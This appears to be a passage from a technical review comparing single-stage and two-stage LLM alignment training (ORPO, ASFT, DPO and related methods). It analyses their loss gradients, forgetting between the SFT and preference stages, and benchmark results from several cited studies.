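Wang and colleagues argue for scoring the answers separately because of an imbalance in the gradient of Bradley-Terry losses. Once the chosen answer is more probable than the rejected one, the loss is more sensitive to a small change in the rejected answer's probability. They infer that such losses teach a model what to avoid faster than what to produce. But this imbalance depends on measuring the change in probability. For log-probabilities, which the network's training gradients act on, DPO's pushes on the two answers are exactly equal and opposite. A stronger argument for separate scoring is that ASFT's push on the chosen answer does not fade when the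 pair is already well separated.

ASFT and DPO nearly tied. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 21.9% on Arena-Hard before further training, 32.5% after ASFT, 31.8% after DPO and 28.4% after ORPO. The difference between ASFT and DPO is well within the test's usual margin of error of about two points, and DPO was very slightly ahead on one of two versions of MT-Bench. ASFT made more errors in mathematical reasoning than the other methods.

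### Why odds and not plain probabilities

ORPO could have used the simpler ratio P(y_w | x) / P(y_l | x) in its preference term. Hong and colleagues argue that this would lower the probability of the rejected answers too much when the model has had no SFT.

Their reasoning starts from the shape of the loss, which flattens out once the score gap is large enough. Suppose the chosen answer has a P of 0.6. Reducing the loss on the pair to about 0.1 takes a score gap of log 9. With odds, the rejected answer's P must fall to 0.14. With plain probabilities, it must fall to 0.07, or to 0.00001 if a beta of 0.2 also multiplies the log-ratio. Hong and colleagues made the same point by drawing 50,000 random pairs of probabilities and plotting the log odds ratios and log probability ratios. The log odds ratios were spread much more widely, so a moderate difference in probability is enough to produce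 a large gap.

Extreme suppression is especially dangerous for a base model because the rejected answer is usually passable assistant writing, and pushing its tokens down hard can also suppress the format and vocabulary that the SFT term is meant to teach. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* also shows that pushing down an already improbable answer moves probability towards the tokens that were already most probable, and that this effect accumulates over many pairs. In a toy model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, positive examples alone made the predictions flatter, while adding equally weighted negative examples made them more peaked. In a real model, prolonged DPO produced text that repeated the same phrase over and over. The thesis analyses DPO, but ORPO also pushes rejected answers down, and many of them are likely to be improbable under a base model from the start.

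Hong and colleagues also trained a model with each ratio under the same settings. With plain probabilities, the average log-probability of the rejected answers quickly fell below −4, meaning a typical token had a probability of less than 2%. With odds, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. The experiment confirms that the odds ratio is gentler, but the paper gives no test scores for the model trained with plain probabilities, so it does not show that the gentler penalty leads to better answers.

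The argument also has little bearing on DPO as people normally use it, because DPO applies beta to the log-probability of the whole answer. On that scale, the gap that required a P of 0.00001 is a change of 11 in log-probability, or less than 0.04 per token for an answer of 300 tokens. The argument shows only that per-token averages combine badly with a small beta. With beta at 1, the difference between using odds and using probabilities is modest, and it nearly disappears when both probabilities are low, because the odds and the probability are then almost equal.

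### ORPO's results in 2024

Hong and colleagues published ORPO in November 2024 at EMNLP, a language processing conference. Their experiments used models that are small and old by current standards, and the chat results below are win rates not corrected for length.

In the most systematic comparison, the team trained OPT models of three sizes in four ways: with ORPO, with SFT alone, with SFT followed by DPO, and with SFT followed by PPO. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model then compared their answers. The table gives ORPO's win rate (%) against each alternative.

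| Dataset and model | Against SFT | Against SFT, then DPO | Against SFT, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 125M | 84.0 | 41.7 | 66.1 |
| HH-RLHF, 350M | 82.7 | 49.4 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF, 1.3B | 78.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| UltraFeedback, 125M | 73.2 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback, 350M | 80.5 | 50.5 | 85.8 |
| UltraFeedback, 1.3B | 69.4 | 57.8 | 65.7 |

ORPO easily beat plain SFT at every size, which is good evidence that the penalty helps. On both datasets, it lost to DPO at the smallest size, matched it at the middle one and beat it at the largest. Hong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that ORPO's advantage grows with scale. Three sizes are weak evidence for such a trend, and the reported standard deviations, all about one point or less, measure variation across repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs. They also ran DPO only at a beta of 0.1. PPO was at a disadvantage because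 it was trained with a 350-million-parameter reward model, while the larger one judged its answers.

The gap widened with Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO scored 6.35%, SFT followed by DPO 0.78%, and SFT alone 0.11%. SFT alone won only about one comparison in 805, so something seems to have gone wrong before DPO began. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model of about the same size had a raw win rate of 3.2% after SFT alone, although it was newer and was trained on UltraChat. Because DPO started from a very weak Phi-2 model, the eightfold difference probably overstates ORPO's advantage.

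With Llama-2 7B, the two-stage baseline's outputs were too poor for Hong and colleagues to evaluate, both after one epoch of SFT and after three further epochs of DPO. ORPO scored 9.44% with the same base model, compared with 4.96% for Meta's own chat version. Hong and colleagues take the baseline's failure as evidence that ORPO learns quickly from limited data. The failure more likely reflects a problem with the baseline's training, because SFT and DPO both work for Tulu 2 7B, a model from the earlier tests of beta that is also built on Llama-2 7B.

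ORPO's answers to the same prompt were less varied. Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts and measured their similarity using numerical representations of the texts from Google's Gemini-Pro. For Phi-2, the average similarity between answers to the same prompt was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with SFT and DPO. For Llama-2, the figures were 0.90 and 0.89. Across different prompts, ORPO's answers were less alike (0.52 against 0.60 for Phi-2), which Hong and colleagues took as a sign that they were more specific to the request. Both comparisons rely on the same weak baselines, and a model that writes poor text can easily seem varied. But the lower variety per prompt is consistent with a loss that keeps raising the probability of one chosen answer and has no reference model to limit the increase.

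One comparison changed only the data, keeping the loss, the base model and lambda the same. The Mistral model that tied with Zephyr was trained on the standard version of UltraFeedback and scored 11.33% on AlpacaEval 2. A second model, trained on a cleaned version of about the same size, scored 12.20%. Each figure has a standard error of nearly one point, so this difference could easily be chance. But the score also rose from 87.9% to 91.4% on the first version of AlpacaEval, where the baseline is weaker, and from 61.6% to 66.2% on IFEval. Cleaning the preference pairs therefore probably helped.

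## Whether training in sequence makes a model forget

Simplicity is one reason to merge the two stages. Fernando and colleagues (2024, later revised) give another. They argue that training in sequence is worse in principle because the model gradually forgets the first stage during the second. They instead alternate DPO and SFT steps in a single run.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that each stage trains on only one of the two losses. When SFT ends, the model is near the lowest SFT loss it can reach. The preference loss usually has its minimum somewhere else, so DPO moves the model away from the SFT minimum. DPO's pull towards the reference model may not prevent this, because it acts only through the answers in the preference dataset. If the SFT examples cover different requests, the model's answers to those requests can change a great deal without affecting the DPO loss. Training on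 both losses together should therefore end with a better combination of the two.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the two datasets conflict, and on whether a low SFT loss is worth keeping at all.

### The theorem

Fernando and colleagues judge a model by a mixed loss:

L_mix = λ · L_DPO + (1 − λ) · L_SFT

Lambda lies between 0 and 1 here, and a lambda of 0.25 gives the SFT loss three times the weight of the DPO loss. The "gap" of a trained model is its mixed loss minus the lowest mixed loss that any parameter setting can achieve.

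The proofs cover a simplified model in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Both losses are then convex, so they have no false minima where training could get stuck. The losses of real neural networks are not convex.

For sequential training they prove a lower bound: there are datasets on which the gap stays above a fixed positive value, however long the two stages run. The proof is an example with one parameter, θ, one preference pair and one SFT example. The two prompts are different, and each has only two possible answers. The losses work out as

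L_DPO = log(1 + exp(θ/2 + 5))

L_SFT = log(1 + exp(−θ/2))

Lowering θ reduces the DPO loss but raises the SFT loss. With lambda at 0.5, the mixed loss is lowest at θ = −5, where both losses are 2.58. Sequential training starts at θ = 0 and runs DPO first, which eventually pushes θ below −10. An SFT stage of the same length then pushes θ back up to 0 or higher. The mixed loss is 2.85 at θ = 0 and increases as θ rises further.

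This proves that bad datasets exist, but not that typical datasets are bad. In the example, a single parameter controls the responses to both prompts, so any improvement on one must harm the other. A network with billions of parameters has far more room to do well on both.

The example also depends on a fixed schedule, and some of the damage in the proof comes from running the second stage for too long. As θ rises from −10 to 0, it passes through the best compromise at −5, so a developer could reach that compromise by stopping the SFT stage at the right moment. With more parameters, stopping early may not work, because the path between the two optima can miss the good compromises.

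Another problem is that the theorem covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of normal practice. That order applies when a developer fine-tunes an aligned model on new examples, and it is probably the more harmful one. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) notes that switching from reinforcement learning to SFT causes substantial degradation. In its measurements, SFT changed the parameters in every layer much more than reinforcement learning did, which could explain why SFT overwrites earlier training.

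Fernando and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, with SFT and DPO in both orders. With DPO first, the sequential models ended up biased towards the SFT objective, even after five epochs of DPO and only one of SFT. With SFT first, sequential training came closer to the best DPO loss than the alternating methods did, but ended further from the best SFT loss. So in the normal order, with SFT first, the model loses fit to the SFT examples while gaining some fit to the preference pairs.

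### ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT

Fernando and colleagues call their alternating method ALRIGHT. Each step is a DPO step with probability lambda, and otherwise an SFT step.

For the same simplified model, they prove an upper bound on ALRIGHT's expected gap after T steps:

gap ≤ α₀ · ‖θ₁ − θ*‖² / (2√T) + α₀ · M² · (2 + log(T − 1)) / (2√T)

Here α₀ sets the step size, ‖θ₁ − θ*‖ is the distance from the starting parameters to the best compromise, and M is an upper bound on the size of the gradients. For large T, the bound shrinks in proportion to log T / √T. That ratio is 0.46 at 100 steps, 0.09 at 10,000 and 0.014 at a million, so progress is slow, but the gap goes to zero. The guarantee holds for any lambda and any pair of datasets that meets the assumptions, including the pair on which sequential training fails.

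MAXRIGHT replaces the random choice with a rule:

1. The developer first trains on each loss separately, to estimate the lowest value it can reach.
2. During the main run, the program calculates how far each loss is above its lowest value, and multiplies the DPO distance by λ and the SFT distance by 1 − λ.
3. It updates the model on whichever loss has the larger result.

Suppose lambda is 0.5, the DPO loss is 0.60 with a best value of 0.40, and the SFT loss is 1.50 with a best value of 1.20. The weighted distances from the best values are 0.10 for DPO and 0.15 for SFT, so the next step is an SFT step. In the main experiments, the program calculated both losses only every ten steps and otherwise reused the last known values. When it calculated both only every 1,000 steps, the model swung back and forth between the two objectives.

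The obvious alternative is to compute both losses at every step and add them, which Fernando and colleagues call Mix. Mix took up to 58% longer than sequential training on Llama-3-8B and more than 50% longer on Pythia-1B. Its results were about as good as those of the alternating methods, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, which took roughly as long as sequential training.

Besides its main run, MAXRIGHT needs two preparatory runs, although a developer can reuse their results for other values of lambda. In the Llama experiment, the reference model for the DPO loss was the base model after four epochs of SFT on the same examples, so a developer who copied this set-up would still have to carry out a separate SFT run.

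### The Llama experiment

Fernando and colleagues' most striking results come from Llama-3-8B. They trained it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains small additional matrices. They used 24,000 examples from Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4, for SFT and 6,000 pairs from HH-RLHF for preference training. Sequential training divided four epochs between the stages, and the joint methods used the corresponding values of lambda. According to the appendix, the sequential runs did SFT first, so the experiment tests the normal order, not the one in the theorem.

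GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers to HH-RLHF test prompts with the chosen answers in that dataset. The models also took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The table gives win rates (%) for three ways of dividing the training, and the range of MMLU scores (%) across them.

| Method | Win rate, 3:1 SFT to DPO | Win rate, 2:2 | Win rate, 1:3 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
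| SFT, then DPO | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 | 72.7–73.2 |
| Naive mixing | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 72.3–73.5 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 72.7–75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 | 72.4–74.2 |

The joint methods lead by 19 to 31 points on win rate, a gap far too large to be chance, while MMLU scores are nearly equal.

The sample answers suggest that the sequential model had lost some of GPT-4's style. Asked what goes in a tackle box, it replied: "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." The jointly trained models gave full inventories. The sequential model was trained last on HH-RLHF and wrote in a similar style to that dataset, where many replies are short and chatty, and some are poor. For a prompt about teaching children to cooperate, the chosen answer recommends punishing those who don't, and Fernando and colleagues call it low in quality. The other models kept more of GPT-4's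 style, and a GPT-4 model judged the answers.

This is real forgetting, and merging the losses prevented much of it. But the experiment trained on good example answers first and weaker preference data second, which is close to a worst case. A second stage on UltraFeedback, where many of the chosen answers are detailed, would probably do less harm. The win rates also aren't corrected for length, and the joint models' sample answers are mostly longer. Both stages used the same learning rate, whereas the Zephyr recipe cut it fortyfold for DPO. A lower rate in the second stage would have changed the model less.

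### Whether a low SFT loss is worth keeping

The mixed loss penalizes a rise in SFT loss. But in two-stage training, SFT mainly prepares the model for the second stage. If people prefer answers that differ from the SFT examples, a model that learns to write those answers will improve even though its SFT loss rises.

Some recent work judges the first stage by how well the model performs after the second. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) lowered the learning rate of the SFT stage and left the preference stage's settings unchanged. The SFT models improved moderately, but the gain after preference training was larger, about 5 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 6 for Mistral. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise distinguishes a model's performance after SFT from its performance after reinforcement learning. A first stage can be useful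 even if the model later forgets part of it, so Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding that a separate SFT stage helps is compatible with the finding that sequential training causes forgetting.

The second stage does not always undo the first. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a model to recognise paraphrases. SFT alone reached an accuracy of 89.87%, and adding DPO to a nearly converged SFT model raised it slightly, to 90.05%. The preference pairs in this task carried nearly the same information as the SFT labels, so there was little conflict between the two objectives.

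A model can also forget what it knew before either stage, and SFT seems to cause more of this forgetting. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven instruction-tuned models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data, and used 28 benchmarks to look for harmful drift from the original models. SFT caused the most damage, DPO caused less, and DPO after SFT partly restored what SFT had harmed. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning after SFT mainly restored lost abilities, but could not do so if SFT had gone on too long.

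Thede and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on MMLU as a test of forgetting. After training on legal data, one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but lost 16.4% on a measure of how well its abilities hold up across languages. The models in the Llama experiment may therefore have lost other abilities even though their MMLU scores stayed level.

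### When a second stage erases a first

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the data determine how much a model forgets. The study used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two successive DPO stages, each with a different goal. It tested four pairs of goals, each in both orders. The table shows accuracy on the first goal, which is the percentage of held-out answer pairs for which the model favours the chosen answer more strongly than the original model did. A score of 50 means no change from the original.

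| Dataset | First goal, then second | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 |
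| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | 82.4 | 84.1 |

Accuracy fell in five of the eight cases, though never back to 50%, and held steady or rose in the other three. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the model learned harmlessness strongly enough to retain it after training on helpfulness, but it learned helpfulness more weakly and lost it after training on harmlessness. On UltraFeedback, instruction-following and honesty overlap so much that training on instruction-following alone raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%.

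The averages also combine gains on some pairs with losses on others. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, 39% of the helpfulness pairs still improved, as measured by the gap in average log-probability per token. The pairs that the model had previously ranked most confidently lost the most on HH-RLHF but gained the most on UltraFeedback.

Bhandari and colleagues then checked whether the second objective directly opposed the first. They compared the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage and found them almost exactly at right angles, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028 (−1 would mean direct opposition). They suggest that forgetting comes from indirect drift, or from no longer training on the earlier data. They acknowledge that this evidence is limited, because they measured only the LoRA parameters and compared against one fixed batch. Gradients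 from small batches are also noisy, and noise pushes a cosine towards zero.

This study used DPO for both stages and had no jointly trained model for comparison, so it can't show that merging the stages would have done better. On HH-RLHF, training for harmlessness alone lowered accuracy on helpfulness to 38.1%, before any second stage. When goals conflict this much, a joint run would also have to give up some performance on each.

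How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained dozens of models on new tasks with SFT and with reinforcement learning, using the same prompts. The further a model's output distribution had moved from the original, measured by KL divergence, the more it had forgotten. Models trained with reinforcement learning learned the new tasks with much smaller shifts. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the difference primarily to on-policy data, since reinforcement learning trains on answers the model already tends to produce. An explicit KL penalty does not seem to be the main reason.

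These results support the claim that DPO's pull towards its reference model is weak protection against forgetting. They also point to a remedy that keeps the two stages separate, which is to build DPO's preference pairs from the SFT model's own answers. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of answers, often from other models, so it doesn't get the benefit of on-policy data. *Retaining by Doing* suggests that approximately on-policy data, such as answers sampled afresh at the start of each epoch, may be enough to reduce forgetting.

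### Replaying the examples

Another remedy is to keep showing the model SFT data during preference training. *LookAlike* (2025) does this in a system that writes plausible wrong answers for multiple-choice maths questions. After a few epochs of DPO alone, the generated errors became longer and less like human-written ones. The developers therefore alternated between SFT and DPO, either every batch or every epoch, and kept whichever schedule worked better. Alternating every batch is close to ALRIGHT with lambda at 0.5, except that ALRIGHT chooses between the two at random.

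Replay doesn't always prevent forgetting. Thede and colleagues found that changes to the training data helped some capabilities and not others. Penalties that kept the whole model close to its starting point reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less from the new data.

### Training in parallel and merging the weights

If the second stage damages the first, one solution is to run both separately from the same base model and then combine the results, as Pentyala, Wang and colleagues (2024) do with SFT and DPO in *PAFT*. Each run produces a set of parameter changes, δ_SFT and δ_DPO, and a merging method adds some combination of the two to the base model. This takes two runs, so it is not strictly single-stage training, but the runs can happen at the same time.

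The main difficulty is interference. If one run makes an important change to a parameter and the other makes a trivial one, averaging dilutes the important change. DPO's changes were already sparse (most were close to zero), but SFT's were not. Pentyala and colleagues therefore added to the SFT loss a penalty on the total absolute size of its changes, which brought more than 90% of them close to zero. They tried five merging methods. One of the best, TIES, keeps only the largest changes from each run, selects an overall direction, up or down, for each parameter, and averages the changes in that direction.

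They used UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for DPO. The table gives average scores (%) on six standard tests, mostly multiple-choice, with ranges across the five merging methods.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 63.5 | 58.8 |
| Sparse SFT, then DPO | 63.9 | 58.9 |
| SFT and DPO in parallel | 57.3–64.7 | 60.9–65.8 |
| Sparse SFT and DPO in parallel | 64.1–65.2 | 65.2–66.3 |

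With sparse SFT, every merging method beat sequential training on both models. Without sparse SFT, the merging method mattered more than whether training was parallel or sequential, and two of the five merged Mistral models scored below the untrained base model's 60.9.

The lead on Mistral is at most 1.4 points over sequential training with the same sparsity penalty. On Llama it is about seven points, but the sequential baseline there looks faulty, since DPO lowered the SFT model's score by nearly four points, whereas it raised Mistral's by almost three. Pentyala and colleagues took their training settings from Zephyr, whose developers had chosen them for Mistral, so they may have suited Llama badly.

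Forgetting is also a doubtful explanation for the Mistral result. DPO alone scored 63.3, almost as much as SFT followed by DPO, and Pentyala and colleagues conclude that the DPO stage discarded much of what SFT had taught. But SFT alone scored slightly below the base model, so DPO had no gain to erase on these tests. UltraChat mainly teaches conversation. Any forgetting of that skill would be easier to see in a chat test, but the comparison between parallel and sequential training did not include one.

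## What a separate supervised stage adds

In the most direct test so far, training in two stages produced a better model than a merged run. Gorbatovski and colleagues, in work presented at ICML 2026, trained Llama 3.1 8B with ORPO and ASFT both in a single stage and as the second stage after SFT. This is evidence against forgetting being the main problem with training in sequence, since a merged run should then have produced the better model.

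### One stage against two

All the runs used UltraFeedback, with its chosen answers as the SFT examples. The merged runs made up to two passes over the data to match the two stages. For the second stage, the team tried each method with the full loss and with the preference term alone.

| Starting model | Loss | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
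| Base | SFT only | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Base | ORPO, full loss | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| Base | ASFT, full loss | 14.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| SFT | ORPO, full loss | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| SFT | ASFT, full loss | 11.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT | ORPO, preference term only | 24.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| SFT | ASFT, preference term only | 16.4 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
| SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

The length-controlled win rates all have standard errors below one point, so ORPO's 9.3-point gain from two-stage training is far too large to be evaluation noise. ASFT's 1.9-point gain is less certain, though its Arena-Hard score also rose by about three points. As a second stage, ORPO did about as well as DPO, scoring slightly higher on the length-controlled measure and slightly lower on the other two.

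Adding a separate SFT stage helped only when the team also dropped the SFT term from the second stage. With its full loss, which includes the SFT term, ORPO scored 13.4% after an SFT stage and 14.8% without one. On this evidence, the main benefit of a separate stage is that the preference loss no longer needs an SFT term.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 24 settings for each merged method (three learning rates, four values of lambda, and one or two passes), but only three learning rates for the second stage. The best merged ORPO run used the highest learning rate they tried, 1e-5, and the highest lambda, 1.0, so even higher values might have worked better. The second-stage search has the same weakness, since ORPO's preference term did best at the lowest rate, 5e-7, and the full ORPO loss did best at the highest, 1e-6. To close the gap, better tuning would have to raise the merged run's win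 rate by almost two thirds, which seems unlikely but possible.

### Adding beta to ORPO and ASFT

Neither ORPO nor ASFT originally had a beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one by multiplying each answer's log-odds by it:

L_OR = −log σ( β · log odds(y_w) − β · log odds(y_l) )

L_align = −log σ( β · log odds(y_w) ) − log σ( −β · log odds(y_l) )

The team used the ORPO and ASFT preference terms as second-stage losses and compared the best beta with a beta of 1, which gives the original terms. On Llama 3.1 8B, with UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for the preference pairs, tuning beta raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 points for ASFT.

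The effect was larger on an easier task, summarising Reddit posts with Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4o compared the summaries with reference summaries. ORPO's win rate rose by 7.0 points to 90.2%, and ASFT's by 43.4 points to 87.2%. Without the tuning, ASFT won only 43.8% of comparisons, while most of the other methods won more than 90%. ASFT's best beta was 0.001 for summaries and 0.1 for chat, while ORPO's was 0.5 for both.

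The team tuned beta only for the second-stage versions, though a merged loss could also have a beta and might benefit from it. Comparing the tuned two-stage scores with the merged run's 14.8% would therefore exaggerate the value of a separate stage. The earlier comparison is fairer because ORPO had no beta in either arm.

### How much data the first stage needs

A separate SFT stage takes little compute if it can be short. To find out how short it can be, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT on 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of UltraChat (2,079 to 207,865 dialogues). They then applied eight preference losses to each resulting model and to the base model.

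With 5 to 10% of UltraChat, the final models reached at least 95% of the length-controlled win rate they had with the full dataset. At the team's batch size of 128, 5% of the data takes about 80 training steps, compared with about 480 for the pass over UltraFeedback. A stage this short probably teaches the model the chat format and an assistant's general manner, but little new knowledge. LIMA's good results with 1,000 examples also suggest this.

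With less than 5%, the best methods were DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Both use a reference model. One possible reason is that they score each answer by how much its probability has changed, so both answers in a pair start from zero even when the model gives them very low probabilities. ORPO and SimPO don't correct for this low starting probability.

The test probably exaggerates how badly preference training works on a base model. For each method, the team reused the learning rate and beta that had worked best after SFT on the full UltraChat dataset. For ORPO, that learning rate was a twentieth of the best rate for a merged run from the base model. The levelling-off at around 10% is more reliable, because models trained on 10% and 100% of the SFT data should need similar settings. But it comes from a single chat test, and a model learning tool use or a new language from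 its SFT data would presumably need much more of that data.

This result weakens the case for merging the stages to save resources. Merging lets a developer skip the SFT stage, but that saves little if most of the stage's benefit comes from 10,000 to 20,000 dialogues.

### The SFT term as the obstacle

The best-tested explanation for the gap is that the SFT term hurts performance once a model can already answer questions. Removing it in the second stage raised ORPO's score by 10.7 points and ASFT's by 5.0. Gorbatovski and colleagues had predicted an improvement because, in their analysis, both preference terms already contain the SFT loss.

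The gradients suggest a more specific reason. The next table shows how strongly each second-stage loss pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. It uses the example pair from the account of ORPO, with normalised probabilities of 0.30 for the chosen answer and 0.25 for the rejected one, and a lambda of 1.

| Second-stage loss | Upward push | Downward push | Ratio | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
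|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Equal | Equal | 1.0 | 23.4 |
| ORPO, preference term only | 0.63 | 0.58 | 1.1 | 24.1 |
| ORPO, full loss | 1.63 | 0.58 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| ASFT, preference term only | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 16.4 |
| ASFT, full loss | 2.00 | 0.33 | 6.0 | 11.4 |

The two losses that push the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down about equally scored 23 to 24%. The three that mostly push the chosen answer's probability up scored 11 to 16%. With those three, much of each training step repeats what the SFT stage has already done.

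This would also explain why ASFT gained so much from a lower beta. At a beta of 0.1, the ratio for the same pair falls from 3.0 to 1.2. ORPO, whose ratio does not depend on beta, gained less.

One pair is only a rough guide to a whole training run, and the losses also differ in that ASFT's is pointwise and the others are pairwise. Still, the best lambda for the merged runs was the highest value in the search, which fits the same explanation because a higher lambda makes the SFT term count for less.

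### The learning rate

In a merged run, no single learning rate may suit both tasks. The best rate for merged ORPO was 1e-5, while the best for its preference term in the second stage was 5e-7, twenty times lower. A base model needs large steps to learn to behave like an assistant, but preference losses can damage a model if the steps are too large.

In these experiments the learning rate fell steadily to zero over each run, so a merged run eventually reached the lower rates. But a run that starts at 1e-5 drops below 1e-6 only in its last tenth. For most of the run, the preference term acts at a rate far above the range the team searched for the second stage.

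None of the experiments described here isolates this explanation. One test would be to lower the learning rate sharply halfway through a merged run without changing the loss. Another would be to gradually reduce the weight of the SFT term during training. If either change closed the gap, it would show that the merged loss can work, although the run would then closely resemble two-stage training.

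### Pairs that are far from the model's own answers

A third possibility is that a base model learns little from preference pairs because it would almost never write either answer. SFT on similar answers makes the model more likely to write answers like these.

The main evidence comes from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, an early study of safety training. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, then ran DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of pairs of answers labeled for both helpfulness and safety. The share of answers that a separate evaluation model judged safe rose from 41.6% before DPO to 55.4% after.

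Adding a round of SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers before DPO raised the final safety rate to 71.8% and also improved helpfulness. Part of this gain came directly from the extra SFT. The paper's main results list a Llama-2 SFT model with a safety rate of 52.1%, which is probably the one with the extra round. If so, DPO added 13.8 points to the original model and 19.7 points to the one already trained on SafeRLHF's answers, so the extra SFT also made DPO more effective.

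Unlike DPO on fixed pairs, PPO trains on answers that the model has just written. Its safety rate was 99.5% without the extra SFT and 99.6% with it, although the extra round did make its answers more helpful. DPO improved greatly when Xu and colleagues replaced the fixed pairs with new answers from the model, labelled by a reward model. Its safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. Both results suggest that a large part of DPO's problem was the mismatch between the model's own answers and those in the fixed pairs, although the second result came from changing the labels as well as the answers.

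The original model had already been through an SFT stage, so the experiment shows the value of matching the SFT data to the pairs but is weaker evidence on whether a base model needs a separate stage. In their slides, Xu and colleagues advise running an additional round of SFT on the accepted answers before DPO, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did in their two-stage runs.

The kind of preference pairs that helps a model most may also change during training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) divides preference training into an early phase, when models benefit most from varied pairs, and a later one, when they benefit most from high-quality pairs. A merged run on one dataset gives the model the same mixture throughout.

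*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that DPO on fixed pairs needed an SFT model to work well, while ORPO appeared to depend less on one. The full ORPO loss's scores from the two starting points, 14.8% and 13.4%, are consistent with this. The SFT term lets ORPO work from a base model, but it also seems to limit how well ORPO does after SFT.

### An earlier comparison on Mistral

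A 2024 comparison found the same difference between ORPO and DPO. *Intuitive Fine-Tuning* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a single-stage method, IFT, that needs only example answers. In ordinary SFT, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, but in use it predicts from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. IFT mixes each correct token with the model's own prediction for that position, so training is more like use.

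The team tested IFT and three other methods on Mistral 7B in two scenarios. In one, they trained the base model directly on UltraFeedback. In the other, they started from a model already trained with SFT on UltraChat. The benchmark average covers five tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Win rate from base (%) | Win rate after SFT (%) | Benchmarks from base (%) | Benchmarks after SFT (%) |
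|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.7 | 7.1 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| DPO | 8.6 | 13.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 |
| ORPO | 12.3 | 12.3 | 57.7 | 57.4 |
| IFT | 13.3 | 14.3 | 59.6 | 58.2 |

The win rates are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2. An SFT stage raised DPO's score by five points and made no difference to ORPO's. Hua and colleagues appear to have used ORPO with its SFT term in both scenarios, so the ORPO row alone doesn't show that a separate stage is useless. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found no benefit from an SFT stage when that term was included.

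On the benchmark averages, however, every method did slightly worse when it followed SFT on UltraChat. Hua and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the objectives of SFT and preference training. The data are a simpler explanation. SFT on UltraChat alone scored 56.0%, while SFT on a mixture of UltraFeedback and UltraChat scored 58.7%. Most of that difference comes from one of the five tests, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The two-stage models also saw far more data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra stage from that of UltraChat.

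Hua and colleagues did find a sign that ORPO's SFT term is harmful. They trained small networks to play Frozen Lake, a simple game with a known best strategy, and measured how far each network's parameters were from those of an optimal one. DPO came closest, followed by IFT, while ORPO and SFT were much further away. They attribute ORPO's result partly to the SFT term. Distance between parameters is a poor measure of behaviour, though, because networks with very different parameters can play the same way.

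### How this fits with forgetting

Fernando and colleagues found that joint training beat two-stage training by 19 to 31 points, while Gorbatovski and colleagues found that two-stage training beat ORPO's merged loss by nine points. These results are compatible because both experiments compared one stage with two but had little else in common.

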